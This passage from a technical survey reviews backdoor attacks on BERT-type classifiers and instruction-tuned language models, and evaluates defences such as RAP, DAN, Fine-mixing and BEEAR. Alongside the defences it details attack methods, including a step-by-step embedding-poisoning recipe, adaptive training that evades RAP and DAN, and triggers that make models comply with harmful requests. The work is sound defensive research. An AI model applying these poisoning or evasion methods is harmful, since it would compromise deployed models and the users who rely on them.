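4. Let the 20 copies vote on the edited versions.

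In one example, the search had to find the trigger "mn" in "It's a mn charming and often affecting journey". After ten rounds, the suspicious part was only that word.

The guarantee concerns a trigger of $n$ tokens (words or word pieces). If each is edited with probability $\omega$, the whole trigger is edited with probability $\omega^n$. The condition for a correct answer is

$$p-(1-\omega^n)>0.5,$$

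where $p$ is a lower confidence bound on the vote share of the label that a clean model would give. With $\omega=0.95$, a one-word trigger requires $p$ to be above 0.55, and a five-word trigger requires 0.73. A ten-word trigger requires 0.90, which is out of reach with 20 votes, since even a unanimous result gives a 95% confidence bound of only 0.86.

Concentrating the edits multiplies the trigger length that the condition allows by $\log\omega_M/\log\omega_H$, where $\omega_M$ is the probability under uniform editing. Raising the probability from 0.80 to 0.95 makes the allowed triggers 4.35 times as long.

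These formulas depend on much stronger assumptions than IBP does. The search must have found the trigger, because otherwise the trigger's words have only the lower editing probability. The noisy model must also agree with a clean fine-tuned model on clean text, which He and colleagues expect to be approximately true when the learning rate is small. A user also cannot check the condition on a suspicious text without knowing which label a clean model would give.

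The table shows clean accuracy followed by attack success rate (ASR) for BERT on SST-2, both in per cent. The first attack is by Kurita and colleagues, the second poisons weights throughout the network, and the third poisons pre-training without requiring knowledge of the later task.

| Defence | Kurita and colleagues | Layerwise poisoning | Task-independent poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGuard | 74.95 / 52.62 | 76.12 / 47.83 | 85.60 / 33.56 |
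| FRS | 82.36 / 45.12 | 85.67 / 34.25 | 91.64 / 18.64 |

FRS is better on both measures, but 45.12% is a high ASR for a defence with a guarantee, far above the 4.2% that Kurita and colleagues measured for a clean model. So on many inputs, either the vote was too close for the condition to hold or one of the assumptions was false. With the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, the first attack's ASR under FRS was lower, at 26.82%. The comparison also puts TextGuard at a disadvantage, because Pei and colleagues designed it for poisoned training data, not poisoned pre-trained weights.

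He and colleagues also report certified accuracies for arbitrary edits to a given share of the tokens. On SST-2, FRS reached 78.92% for edits to 10% of the tokens and 73.58% for 20%, compared with 72.34% and 65.16% for TextGuard. These figures are more plausible as estimates of resistance to triggers than as guarantees against every edit. A classifier with a genuine 20% certificate for labelling "This is a good film" positive would also have to label "This is a bad film" positive, because only one word in five differs.

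## Robustness-aware perturbations as a test for poisoned inputs

RAP, the detector Yang and colleagues proposed in 2021, finds triggered texts by checking whether the classifier's output is stable. It adds one specially trained word to a text and flags the text if the output hardly changes.

### Why a trigger should make a text stable

The argument for RAP compares backdoor training with adversarial training. If $t$ is the trigger and $t+x$ is the text $x$ with the trigger inserted, it goes as follows:

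1. Backdoor training lowers the average loss on triggered texts, $\mathbb{E}_x[L(f(t+x;\theta),y_T)]$.
2. The attacker wants the trigger to work on every text, so this is equivalent to lowering the largest loss, $\max_x L(f(t+x;\theta),y_T)$.
3. Adversarial training also lowers a largest loss, taken over small changes to a training text. In a backdoor, the trigger takes the place of the training text, $y_T$ is its label, and the words of $x$ are the change. Backdoor training is therefore adversarial training on a single example, with whole texts as the perturbations.
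4. Adversarial training makes a model's answer resistant to the perturbations it covers. The model should therefore keep giving the target label whatever words surround the trigger, including one that a defender adds.
5. Clean texts have had no such training, so an added word can change their probabilities much more.

The difference between triggered and clean texts is the robustness gap that RAP relies on.

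Step 2 is too strong, because the model with the lowest average loss on triggered texts may not have the lowest maximum loss. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.01 on 99 triggered texts and 3.0 on the hundredth, while another has a loss of 0.05 on all hundred. The first has a lower average, 0.04 against 0.05, but a far higher maximum. The two objectives agree only if the model can bring the loss to zero on every triggered text, and Yang and colleagues' attacks on IMDB reviews succeeded on only about 96.3% of texts.

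A low average loss still limits how many triggered texts can lose the target label. With two labels, a triggered text loses the target label only if its loss is at least 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. If the average loss is 0.01, at most $0.01/0.693$, or 1.4%, of the triggered texts can lose it. A detector can tolerate that many exceptions. But the limit applies only to texts like those in training, and a text with a strange word at the front may be unlike them.

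Yang and colleagues tested whether a backdoor trigger still works in text unlike ordinary reviews. They planted a backdoor in BERT classifiers of Amazon reviews, with "cf" as the trigger and "positive" as the target label, and built 20,000 artificial texts of 200 words each. When they planted the backdoor by data poisoning, the trigger worked on 99.99% of ordinary reviews, 99.84% of texts made of Wikipedia sentences and 99.56% of texts made of random words. When they altered only the trigger's word vector, it worked on at least 99.98% of each kind of text.

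This is good evidence that the label stays the same under almost any change to the surrounding text, but weaker evidence about the probability, which RAP measures. Yang and colleagues also don't report how often the same models labelled random words "positive" without the trigger.

*BDMMT* (2023) reports a similar gap when the network is perturbed instead of the text. The experiment used 100 copies of a backdoored IMDB classifier, each with the signs of some randomly chosen neurons' outputs flipped. Across these copies, predictions changed much more for 100 clean reviews than for 100 triggered ones. The paper suggests that a backdoor depends on a few neurons, which random changes usually miss, while an ordinary prediction depends on many.

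### How RAP works

The defender has a finished model, a small set of clean texts and a label to protect, such as "positive". Setting up and using RAP takes four steps:

1. Choose a rare word, say "mb", and put it at the start of every clean text that has the protected label. At the start, it is safe when the model cuts off long texts.
2. Train the word's vector so that adding the word lowers the probability of the protected label by a moderate amount. Leave every other number in the model alone.
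3. Record the drop in probability for each clean text. For a false rejection rate (FRR) of 1%, set the threshold so that 1% of the drops lie below it.
4. Classify each incoming text. If it gets the protected label, add the word and classify it again. Flag the text if the drop is below the threshold.

Because only one vector changes, texts without "mb" get the same predictions as before.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the protected label, $m$ the added word and $d(x)=p(x)-p(m+x)$ the drop. Step 2 minimises the two-sided loss

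$$L_{RAP}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\lambda\max(0,\;c_{low}-d(x))+\max(0,\;d(x)-c_{up})\big], \qquad (5)$$

where $c_{low}$ and $c_{up}$ are the smallest and largest drops the defender wants and $\lambda$ is normally 1. With bounds of 0.1 and 0.3, which are also the main settings of Yang and colleagues, three clean reviews might contribute the following:

| Drop | Shortfall below 0.1 | Excess above 0.3 | Loss |
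|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Training strengthens the word's effect on the first review, weakens it on the third and leaves the second as it is.

The upper bound matters because a very strong word might also override the trigger, making triggered texts react like clean ones. Yang and colleagues found it very hard, and sometimes impossible, to find an existing word that lowered the probability for all clean texts by a controlled amount, so they trained a vector instead.

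Suppose that adding "mb" lowers the probability of the positive class by less than 0.08 for ten of 1,000 clean positive reviews. The threshold for an FRR of 1% is then 0.08. When the defender adds "mb" to a new clean review, its probability of being positive falls from 0.97 to 0.78. The drop is 0.19, so the review passes. The negative review about "contrived situations" has a probability of 0.99 with the trigger "cf", and 0.98 once the defender also adds "mb". The drop is 0.01, so RAP flags it. RAP would also wrongly flag a clean review whose probability dropped by only 0.05.

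### The existence theorem

Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a suitable vector exists for a classifier with two labels. They assume a vector that lowers the target label's probability by at least $\delta$ on every clean text of the target class. If this vector is short enough, it lowers the probability by less than $\delta$ on every triggered text, so a threshold of $\delta$ separates the two groups perfectly.

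The proof, in outline, starts with a clean negative review whose vectors have been moved so slightly that the model still labels it negative. By assumption, inserting the trigger turns even this moved review positive. The probability of a positive label therefore stays above one half throughout a small region around the triggered review. This limits how steeply the probability can fall there, and so how much adding a short vector can lower it.

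One assumption is that the trigger works on every input that the model would otherwise give another label, including vectors that correspond to no real text. The random-word test supports this for nearly all inputs, but the trigger failed on 0.44% of the random texts after data poisoning, and on 3.7% of the triggered IMDB reviews. The defence therefore can't be expected to separate poisoned inputs from clean ones perfectly.

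The proof also treats an inserted word as a small vector added to the input, and approximates the probability as linear over short distances. But in BERT, inserting a word at the front shifts the position of every other word, and loss (5) does not limit the length of the trained vector.

The condition on length is more demanding than it looks. Let $s$ be the length of the added vector, and $G$ the steepest slope of the target label's probability at any clean text of the other class. If triggered texts get the target label with a probability close to 1, the theorem's formulas require at least

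$$\frac{\delta}{s}>6G.$$

The added vector must therefore lower the probability on clean positive reviews at more than six times the steepest rate found at clean negative ones. Yang and colleagues measured neither rate, but they point to universal adversarial perturbations, tiny changes that make a network misclassify practically any input. These make the condition plausible, but the evidence for RAP has to come from experiments.

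### Results against inserted words and sentences

Yang and colleagues compared RAP with two earlier detectors, STRIP and ONION. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) counts all three among the most representative defences that screen inputs at test time.

STRIP uses the same idea as RAP but with random changes. It makes 20 copies of a text, replaces a share of the words in each with words from texts of other classes, and averages the entropy of the predictions. Entropy is lower when a prediction is more confident. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.056, while 0.6 and 0.4 have 0.673. STRIP flags texts with low average entropy because their predictions stay confident despite the replacements. However, it can replace the trigger too. If it replaces 40% of the words, a single trigger word will be missing from eight of the 20 copies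 on average.

ONION removes words that don't belong before the classifier labels the text. To find them, it deletes each word in turn and uses the language model GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of the remaining text, a measure of how unexpected it is. ONION removes the words whose deletion makes the perplexity fall sharply. This works against a trigger such as "cf", but deleting one word from a fluent trigger sentence hardly changes the perplexity.

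The tests used BERT on film, business and product reviews (IMDB, Yelp and Amazon) and on two collections of offensive messages (Twitter and Jigsaw). The protected labels were "positive" and "inoffensive". The three attacks were a rare word planted through poisoned data, a sentence planted in the same way, and embedding poisoning, which changes only the trigger's word vector. The trigger sentence for IMDB was "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend." All the attacks had a success rate above 95%.

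The table gives the false acceptance rate (FAR) in per cent for STRIP, ONION and RAP, in that order. The defenders set each threshold to give a false rejection rate (FRR) of about 1% on the clean texts available to them.

| Dataset | Sentence | Rare word | Embedding poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 27.78 / 99.23 / 1.35 | 3.88 / 7.72 / 0.20 | 1.12 / 6.58 / 0.52 |
| Yelp | 31.02 / 99.53 / 0.07 | 31.38 / 3.46 / 0.00 | 48.01 / 3.62 / 0.02 |
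| Amazon | 1.37 / 100.00 / 0.00 | 5.08 / 4.76 / 0.01 | 23.04 / 5.36 / 0.07 |
| Twitter | 29.85 / 93.58 / 0.03 | 10.75 / 52.20 / 0.00 | 87.89 / 55.90 / 0.18 |
| Jigsaw | 82.81 / 98.68 / 0.08 | 72.84 / 27.66 / 0.00 | 68.82 / 27.23 / 9.67 |

RAP had the lowest FAR in all fifteen cases. In fourteen of them, it let through fewer than 1.4% of the triggered texts. The exception was embedding poisoning on Jigsaw, where allowing an FRR of 5% would still have left a FAR of 6.13%. The comparison gave STRIP an advantage, since Yang and colleagues picked the best share of words to replace for each attack and dataset, which a real defender could not do without knowing the attack.

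ONION did worse on offensive messages than on reviews, even when the triggers were rare words. Insults also raise perplexity, so ONION tends to delete them, and an offensive message without its insults looks inoffensive. RAP avoids this problem because it only adds a word.

RAP also needs the least computation of the three. It classifies each text twice, while STRIP classifies it 21 times. For an IMDB review of about 230 words, ONION needs over 200 perplexity calculations as well as a classification.

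A user may also fine-tune the backdoored model on clean data before using it. Yang and colleagues expected this to weaken the backdoor, so they lowered the bounds in loss (5) to 0.05 and 0.2. They planted backdoors using Yelp, Amazon or Jigsaw and fine-tuned the models on IMDB or Twitter. At an FRR of about 1%, the FAR for trigger sentences was between 0.00% and 2.21%. For the attack by Kurita and colleagues, which was designed to survive fine-tuning, the FAR was between 0.62% and 8.86%.

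### When the backdoor is weaker

Some of the same researchers retested RAP and got less favourable results. In *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) compared it with their own detector, DAN, at an FRR of 5%. They used six attacks when the victim deployed the model directly and five when the victim first fine-tuned it on SST-2. The table shows the average FAR in per cent.

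| Setting | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, used directly | 77.40 | 39.53 | 9.31 | 0.51 |
| IMDB, used directly | 27.20 | 25.09 | 13.62 | 3.12 |
| Twitter, used directly | 36.52 | 67.69 | 18.58 | 9.47 |
| Poisoned on IMDB, fine-tuned on SST-2 | 63.56 | 43.66 | 21.56 | 0.01 |
| Poisoned on Yelp, fine-tuned on SST-2 | 76.91 | 56.53 | 79.06 | 0.00 |

RAP still beat STRIP and ONION in four of the five settings, but its results varied widely. After fine-tuning, its FAR against the attack by Kurita and colleagues was 0.00% when the attacker had used IMDB and 100.00% when the attacker had used Yelp. On IMDB without fine-tuning, its FAR against a rare word was 0.15%, close to the original result. But its FAR against embedding poisoning was 18.75%, compared with 0.46% in the original experiments at the same nominal FRR.

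Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to weaker backdoors. When the attacker changes only one word vector, or the user fine-tunes the model on clean data, triggered texts lose some of their unusual stability, so adding RAP's word lowers their probabilities too. This fits the original argument, because the robustness gap comes from training the model to let the trigger override the rest of any text, and later training can partly undo this.

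RAP's FAR also varied with the model. For trigger sentences on SST-2, it was 43.60% with BERT, 76.09% with DeBERTa and 93.52% with RoBERTa.

DAN measures how far a text lies from clean texts inside the network, rather than how stable its output is. After each of BERT's twelve layers, it takes the vector that summarises the text and computes its distance to the centre of the nearest class of clean texts, allowing for how widely clean texts spread in each direction. It then puts the twelve distances on a common scale and flags the text if the largest is too high. This takes a single run of the model. DAN's low error rates show that triggered texts can still differ clearly from clean ones inside the network when their output probabilities react normally to an added word.

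### Subtler triggers

The original tests used only fixed words and fixed sentences as triggers. Yang and colleagues suggested that their argument would also cover triggers that vary from text to text, if each trigger is treated as a draw from a distribution, but later tests do not support this.

*BDMMT* compares detectors on harder triggers. These include a biblical style, a sentence that must contain three particular common words, sentences that a language model writes afresh for each text, and letters replaced by look-alikes that BERT can't read. The paper's detector, also called BDMMT, uses the network disturbances described earlier. The defender plants known backdoors in copies of the model, disturbs those copies at random, and trains a small network to recognise how the predictions for triggered texts change. Each cell gives the FRR, then the FAR, in per cent.

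| Trigger | Data | RAP | BDMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three common words | IMDB | 5.55 / 94.45 | 4.25 / 10.63 |
| Freshly written sentences | IMDB | 5.43 / 96.67 | 1.83 / 3.37 |
| Biblical style | SST-2 | 5.07 / 99.09 | 5.40 / 7.88 |
| Look-alike letters | IMDB | 5.43 / 100.00 | 2.83 / 0.00 |
| Look-alike letters | AG News | 5.04 / 0.07 | 17.70 / 0.00 |

A detector that flagged 5% of all texts at random would have a FAR of 95%, so RAP was no better than guessing in the first four rows. Yet it caught almost all the poisoned texts with look-alike letters on AG News, so the type of trigger alone does not determine whether RAP works.

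BDMMT's success suggests that triggered texts still behave unusually even when adding one word doesn't reveal this. But BDMMT needs a large amount of clean data and hundreds of altered models. It also learns from backdoors similar to the attacker's, so its success may not be due entirely to the robustness gap.

*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) reports that RAP missed 91.7% to 100% of texts with a sentence-structure trigger, across three BERT-type models and three datasets. In the same tests, RAP also missed 97.1% to 100% of texts with rare-word triggers, which it had caught almost perfectly in the original experiments. The paper uses the version of RAP in OpenBackdoor, a toolkit from Cui, Yuan and colleagues' *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*. The toolkit's RAP code or settings may partly explain the high miss rates, so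 these figures are poor evidence that RAP is especially weak against sentence-structure triggers.

In *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023), the attacker uses GPT-3.5 to rewrite training texts in a chosen style. The rewritten texts keep correct labels, as in *BITE*. With 1% of the data poisoned, a biblical style had an ASR of 96.7% on a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews. RAP lowered this only to 95.1%, and it lowered the ASR of an inserted sentence from 86.1% to 85.2%. These results are in line with RAP's poor results on RoBERTa in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

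*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that both RAP and ONION failed against triggers based on sentences, styles and sentence structures. Even if one implementation is in doubt, the several sets of experiments together rule out RAP as a general detector. A possible reason for the failures is that a style or sentence structure is spread over the whole text, so adding a strange word at the front may disturb the trigger itself, whereas it leaves a trigger word such as "cf" intact.

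Later work still uses the idea behind RAP. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) lists BBCaL, a 2024 detector that gradually changes the input and measures how consistent the model's predictions remain. BBCaL needs only the model's predictions, while RAP needs access to the embedding table.

### Attackers who train against the test

Yang and colleagues noted that an attacker could try to close the robustness gap during backdoor training. Shaik, Ceron Viveros and Addluri (2022) tried this on BERT with the IMDB dataset in *Backdoor Attack against NLP models with Robustness-Aware Perturbation defense*. They trained the model so that triggered texts reacted to added words much as clean texts do. RAP's false acceptance rate rose from 16.5% to between 70.3% and 95.9%, with a false rejection rate of 4% to 5% and clean accuracy of 93%. The attacker did not need to know which word the defender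 would add.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Even without the extra training, RAP's FAR ranged from 16.5% to 98%, depending on how long each stage of training lasted. For example, training RAP's word for five passes instead of fifteen raised the FAR from 16.5% to 96.5%. Shaik and colleagues compared their attack with the lowest of the four baseline results. The study also used only one dataset and one trigger, and doesn't show how much the results would vary between repeats of the same run.

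Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness while testing DAN. In an adaptive attack on DAN, they trained backdoored SST-2 models to keep the internal vectors of triggered texts close to those of clean texts. The attack weakened RAP more than DAN. With a rare-word trigger, RAP's FAR rose from 0.61% to 98.74%, while DAN's rose from 0.00% to 1.48%. With a trigger sentence, RAP's FAR rose from 43.60% to 98.75%, while DAN's rose from 0.27% to 10.16%.

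Shaik and colleagues propose a second check that uses another word whose trained vector raises the probability of the protected label. Triggered texts from their attack should not show this rise. They did not test this, and an attacker who knew about the second check could train against it too.

### RAP and robustness to word substitutions

RAP does not defend against word substitution attacks. It changes one vector that ordinary texts never use, so the classifier labels altered reviews as before. Its detection rule is also poorly suited to finding these reviews, because it accepts a text as clean when adding RAP's word lowers the probability sharply. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, which often leaves a text only just on the wrong side of the boundary between labels, where the added word should have that effect. *BDMMT* cites earlier work in which altering the network changed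 predictions more often for adversarial inputs than for clean ones. Predictions for triggered inputs changed less often than those for clean inputs.

A defender who wants protection from both attacks might therefore train a robust classifier and then apply RAP, but robust training could shrink the difference between clean and triggered texts that RAP relies on. Suppose RAP's word lowers the probability by 0.1 to 0.3 on clean texts and by up to 0.02 on triggered ones. If robust training made the clean drops ten times smaller, they would lie between 0.01 and 0.03, and no threshold could separate the two groups well.

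However, the defender can retrain RAP's word after the robust training and make its vector strong enough to restore the drops on clean texts. The defence then depends on whether the stronger word also affects triggered texts, which the theorem doesn't settle. Its condition compares the slopes at clean texts of the two classes, so robust training that halved both would leave the comparison unchanged. The added vector would need to be longer, though, which makes the proof's straight-line approximation less reliable.

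The effect on RAP probably depends on the type of robust training. DNE, ASCC and SEM cover only synonym swaps, so they may leave clean texts quite sensitive to an inserted word. Ball training, which is not limited to synonyms, is more likely to reduce the effect of the word RAP inserts, and training on inserted text might reduce it further. Robust training on poisoned data could also make triggered texts more stable, which would preserve some of the gap in sensitivity between clean and triggered texts.

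No published experiment appears to test this directly. Shaik and colleagues describe their method as adversarial training on clean samples, but all the examples they added contained the trigger, so the training narrowed the gap by making triggered texts less stable. Chen and colleagues also changed the behaviour of triggered texts. A direct test would plant the same backdoor in an ordinary classifier and in one trained to resist word substitutions, retrain RAP's perturbation word for each, and compare their false acceptance rates at the same false rejection rate.

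## Experiments on removing backdoors through embeddings

RAP screens the texts that reach a poisoned model but doesn't change the model. A defender who wants to keep using the model may prefer to remove the backdoor. The embedding layer is a natural place to start, because an attacker can plant a backdoor there without changing the rest of the model.

### A backdoor in a single word vector

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, introduced embedding poisoning, one of the attacks in the tests of RAP. The attacker takes a finished, clean classifier, picks a rare word such as "cf", and proceeds as follows:

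1. Insert "cf" at a random position in each text of a batch.
2. Compute the loss for the target label and its gradient with respect to the vector for "cf".
3. Move that vector a step in the direction that lowers the loss, leaving every other weight alone.
4. Rescale the vector to its original length, which makes the change harder to notice.
5. Repeat with new texts.

In the earlier example, the score for "negative" was $3v_1+4v_2$, and "dull" scored 2.0. Suppose the classifier adds up the scores of a text's words, and the embedding of "cf" starts at $(0.5,\,0)$. The vector of the same length that lowers the score most is $(-0.3,\,-0.4)$, which scores −2.5. "Dull cf" then scores −0.5, so the classifier labels it positive.

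On SST-2, the attack raised BERT's ASR from 8.96% to 100%. Clean accuracy stayed at 92.55% because the attack changes only one vector, as RAP does with its added word. When the attacker used Wikipedia passages instead of film reviews, the ASR was still 100% on SST-2 and 98.61% on IMDB. By contrast, retraining the whole model on poisoned Wikipedia text cut clean accuracy on SST-2 to 62.39%.

The same technique works on newer models. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that a single optimised vector can deadlock a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The attacker can attach the vector to a rare symbol or to a common phrase such as "Step-by-step reasoning:", because the vector causes the deadlock regardless of what the trigger means.

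An obvious remedy is to fine-tune the model on clean data, but, as in the attack by Kurita and colleagues, this hardly changes the vector of a rare word. With learning rate $\eta$, a training step changes the vector of a word $w$ by

$$v_w\leftarrow v_w-\eta\sum_{i:\,w_i=w}\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i},$$

where the sum runs over the positions at which $w$ occurs. If "cf" never occurs in the clean data, the sum is empty and the vector stays put, apart from a slight shrinkage if the training penalises large weights. The later layers do change, and they could stop responding to the vector. In the example, though, the training step that moved the weights from 3 and 4 to 3.083 and 3.985 would only change the contribution of "cf" from −2.50 to −2.52.

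Experiments with BERT gave similar results. After three passes of fine-tuning on clean data, Yang and colleagues still measured an ASR of 100% on SST-2 and 98.84% on IMDB. When they planted the backdoor using SST-2 and then fine-tuned on IMDB, the ASR was still 98.33% with embedding poisoning but fell to 34.60% with ordinary data poisoning.

They suggest checking for triggers by inserting each rare word in the vocabulary into a few clean texts and looking for one that gives all the texts the same label. This simple check should expose most single-word triggers but would miss triggers that are phrases or styles.

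### Comparing the vectors with the originals

Many poisoned classifiers started as a public model such as BERT, whose original weights the defender can download from a trusted source. *Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) uses these weights in two ways.

Embedding purification compares each word's vector with its original. In ordinary fine-tuning, frequent words move further than rare ones, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their frequency. A trigger is rare in normal text but moves a long way, either because the attacker changed it directly or because it occurred often in the poisoned data. The method therefore gives each word the score

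$$\frac{\|v_w-v_w^{\text{original}}\|}{\log\max(f_w,\,20)},$$

where $f_w$ is the word's frequency in a large collection of normal text, and restores the original vectors of the 200 highest-scoring words. In the example, "cf" moved by 0.89 and has a frequency below 20, so its score is 0.30. A word that occurs 22,000 times and moved by 0.4 scores only 0.04. In a poisoned SST-2 model, the real trigger scored 0.44 and all other words less than 0.1.

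Fine-mixing resets a random selection of the weights in the rest of the network to their original values, then fine-tunes the resulting model on a small clean dataset. The reset weakens both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its task, but fine-tuning on clean data restores only the model's ability to do its task. On SST-2, Fine-mixing worked best when it reset about 80% of the weights.

With 64 clean texts, ordinary fine-tuning left the attack success rate (ASR) at nearly 100% for all seven word and sentence attacks on three review datasets. Fine-mixing with purification reduced the average ASR to 16.64% on SST-2, 17.92% on IMDB and 12.03% on Amazon, while clean accuracy fell by about two points. On SST-2, the repaired models reached 89.53% accuracy, while training the original BERT on the same 64 texts reached only 76.10%, so repairing the poisoned model was more accurate than starting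 again from the original.

For embedding poisoning on SST-2, Zhang and colleagues found that adding purification to fine-mixing reduced the ASR from 44.63% to 14.25%. They also combined purification with fine-pruning, an older defence that sets some weights to zero before fine-tuning. This removed most of the effect of attacks that manipulate the trigger's vector, but the ASR of ordinary data poisoning stayed at 100%, so its backdoor must have survived in the later layers.

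Backdoors were hardest to remove in tasks that compare two sentences. With a trigger sentence and 64 clean examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 88.71% for detecting duplicate questions and 86.02% for matching questions to answers. With 512 examples, it fell to 37.75% and 21.85%, but clean accuracy was about ten points below normal.

Zhang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that penalised the length of the trigger's vector during training, which made purification harder. Random mixing still reduced the ASR to 21.85% on SST-2 and 32.48% on the question-answer task. A variant that kept the most-changed weights left the ASR at about 60% on both, presumably because it kept more of the attacker's changes.

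### Watching which vectors move

A defender who trains the model can track how the embedding vectors change during training. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, poisoned 10% of SST-2 and found that the trigger's vectors moved further than those of other words. This is probably because a trigger always appears with the same label, so its updates keep moving its vectors in one direction, while the updates for an ordinary word partly cancel out.

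The difference is much clearer when only the embedding layer is trained. For a rare-word trigger, the gap in distance moved was almost 0.1, compared with 0.01 when all layers were trained. With the other layers frozen, the model can learn only by changing the word vectors.

The method looks for suspicious words in three rounds and flags those whose vectors moved furthest in any of them:

1. Train only the embedding layer, with the rest of the network frozen.
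2. Do the same without the middle layers, so that the embedding layer feeds the final classifier directly.
3. Delete the words flagged in round 2 from the data and repeat that round, which can expose triggers that stronger ones had hidden.

In each flagged vector, it then replaces the numbers that moved more than a threshold with the corresponding numbers from the vector of the padding token, a meaningless filler that brings texts to equal length. The threshold is set by the average movement of all words. For example, if "cf" went from $(0.50,\,0.00)$ to $(0.48,\,-0.40)$, the threshold is 0.05 and the padding vector is $(0.01,\,0.02)$, the repaired vector is $(0.48,\,0.02)$. Finally, the defender fine-tunes the model on a little clean data.

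The table shows BERT's ASR before and after the repair, in per cent. OLID is a collection of offensive messages.

| Trigger | SST-2 | OLID | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100 → 5.97 | 100 → 4.04 | 100 → 0.83 |
| Sentence | 100 → 5.50 | 100 → 5.17 | 100 → 1.58 |
| Biblical style | 54.72 → 6.79 | 52.33 → 5.33 | 73.72 → 11.47 |
| Sentence structure | 90.46 → 24.36 | 97.61 → 12.77 | 100 → 37.39 |

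Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.7 points. When Jiang and colleagues poisoned only 0.7% of the SST-2 data with a trigger sentence, the method still cut the ASR from 92.37% to 7.36%, while the best of six other defences left it at 38.27%.

When Jiang and colleagues restored the flagged words' original vectors instead of using the padding vector, the ASR for a trigger sentence was still 99.88%. Ordinary training moves a word's vector only a little, so the original is probably close enough to the poisoned one that the later layers respond to it too, while the padding vector is farther away.

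Other evidence suggests that a backdoor also responds to variants close to its trigger. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes a language model with the trigger "James Bond". Changing "James" to "Jim" or "Bond" to "Bind" lowered the ASR, but it remained notable. Repairing only the exact trigger's vector may therefore leave some of its neighbours able to activate the backdoor.

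### Training the model to ignore the trigger

*MIC* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) aims to prevent a word-level backdoor from forming. It trains the classifier with metric learning, which FTML also uses, and contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give matching inputs similar internal vectors and other inputs dissimilar ones. The paper reports better results than existing defences on several datasets.

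If metric learning gives synonyms almost the same vectors, as FTML does, the later layers have little information from which to learn a backdoor based on the attacker's choice of synonyms. Like SEM, this approach would not affect an inserted trigger such as "cf", but a contrastive loss could help if the texts it treated as matching differed by the inserted word.

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* uses such pairs to repair a model that already has a backdoor. It is motivated by a weakness of gradient ascent, a common unlearning method that raises the loss for the target label on triggered texts. Suppose a triggered article about world news has probabilities of 0.90 for "sports" (the target), 0.06 for "business", 0.03 for "world" and 0.01 for "science". Gradient ascent lowers the score for "sports" and raises the score for each other label in proportion to its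 probability. "Business" gains most, so the trigger may start to produce that wrong label instead. The ASR would then be low even though the trigger still determined the model's prediction.

The alternative is to train the model to give a clean text $x$ and its triggered version $x^t$ the same output. The loss has four parts:

$$L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda_2\big(1-\cos(h(x),h(x^t))\big)+\lambda_3\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2.$$

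$L_{\text{clean}}$ is the usual classification loss on clean texts. $L_{\text{pred}}$ measures the difference between the two texts' label probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. The third term compares their internal vectors $h$, and the last keeps the weights $\theta$ near their starting values $\theta_0$. If the divergence for a pair is at most 0.02, no label's probability can differ by more than 0.1 between the two texts, so a label that leads by more than 0.2 on one text is also the top label on the other. This is a form of robustness to word changes, but here the change is the trigger, whereas synonym training uses synonyms.

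The defender therefore has to know the trigger or estimate it. In the experiments, a clustering program picked out training texts whose representations in the network formed small, tight groups. The words, phrases or sentence structures typical of those texts served as the estimated trigger. The paper doesn't measure how often this detection was wrong, so its results measure detection and repair together.

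The main measure was the gap in accuracy on triggered texts between the repaired model and one retrained on clean data. The method had a smaller gap than the strongest rival in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. For Llama 2 on SST-2 with a sentence-structure trigger, the gap was 0.36 points, compared with 12.10 for the rival. However, the rivals often did better at preventing flips to the target label.

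### A common shift in instruction-tuned models

Besides changing a label, a trigger in an instruction-following language model can make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, or write insecure code. For harmful requests, the ASR is the share of triggered requests that the model complies with.

Clean fine-tuning is unreliable here too. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, planted a backdoor triggered by a Shakespearean quotation, then trained the models on 50 examples of refusals. The ASR fell from 56% to 6% for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B but rose from 82% to 88% for Llama-3.2-3B.

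In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the internal vectors of prompts with and without triggers at the ninth of 32 layers in several poisoned models. In each model, the trigger moved the vectors in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. A defender can therefore search for a shift that has the trigger's effect without having to guess the trigger's words.

BEEAR does this in two alternating stages. The inner stage searches for a single shift $\delta$, added to the internal vectors of the last five tokens of every prompt, that makes the model behave badly:

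$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^{\text{bad}}\big)-L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big].$$

Here $F_\theta(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output for the harmful request $x_i$ with the shift in place. The bad response is just the word "Sure", and the safe one is the model's own refusal without a trigger. The outer stage changes the weights so that the model refuses despite the shift and still answers ordinary prompts $x'_j$ with the desired responses $y'_j$:

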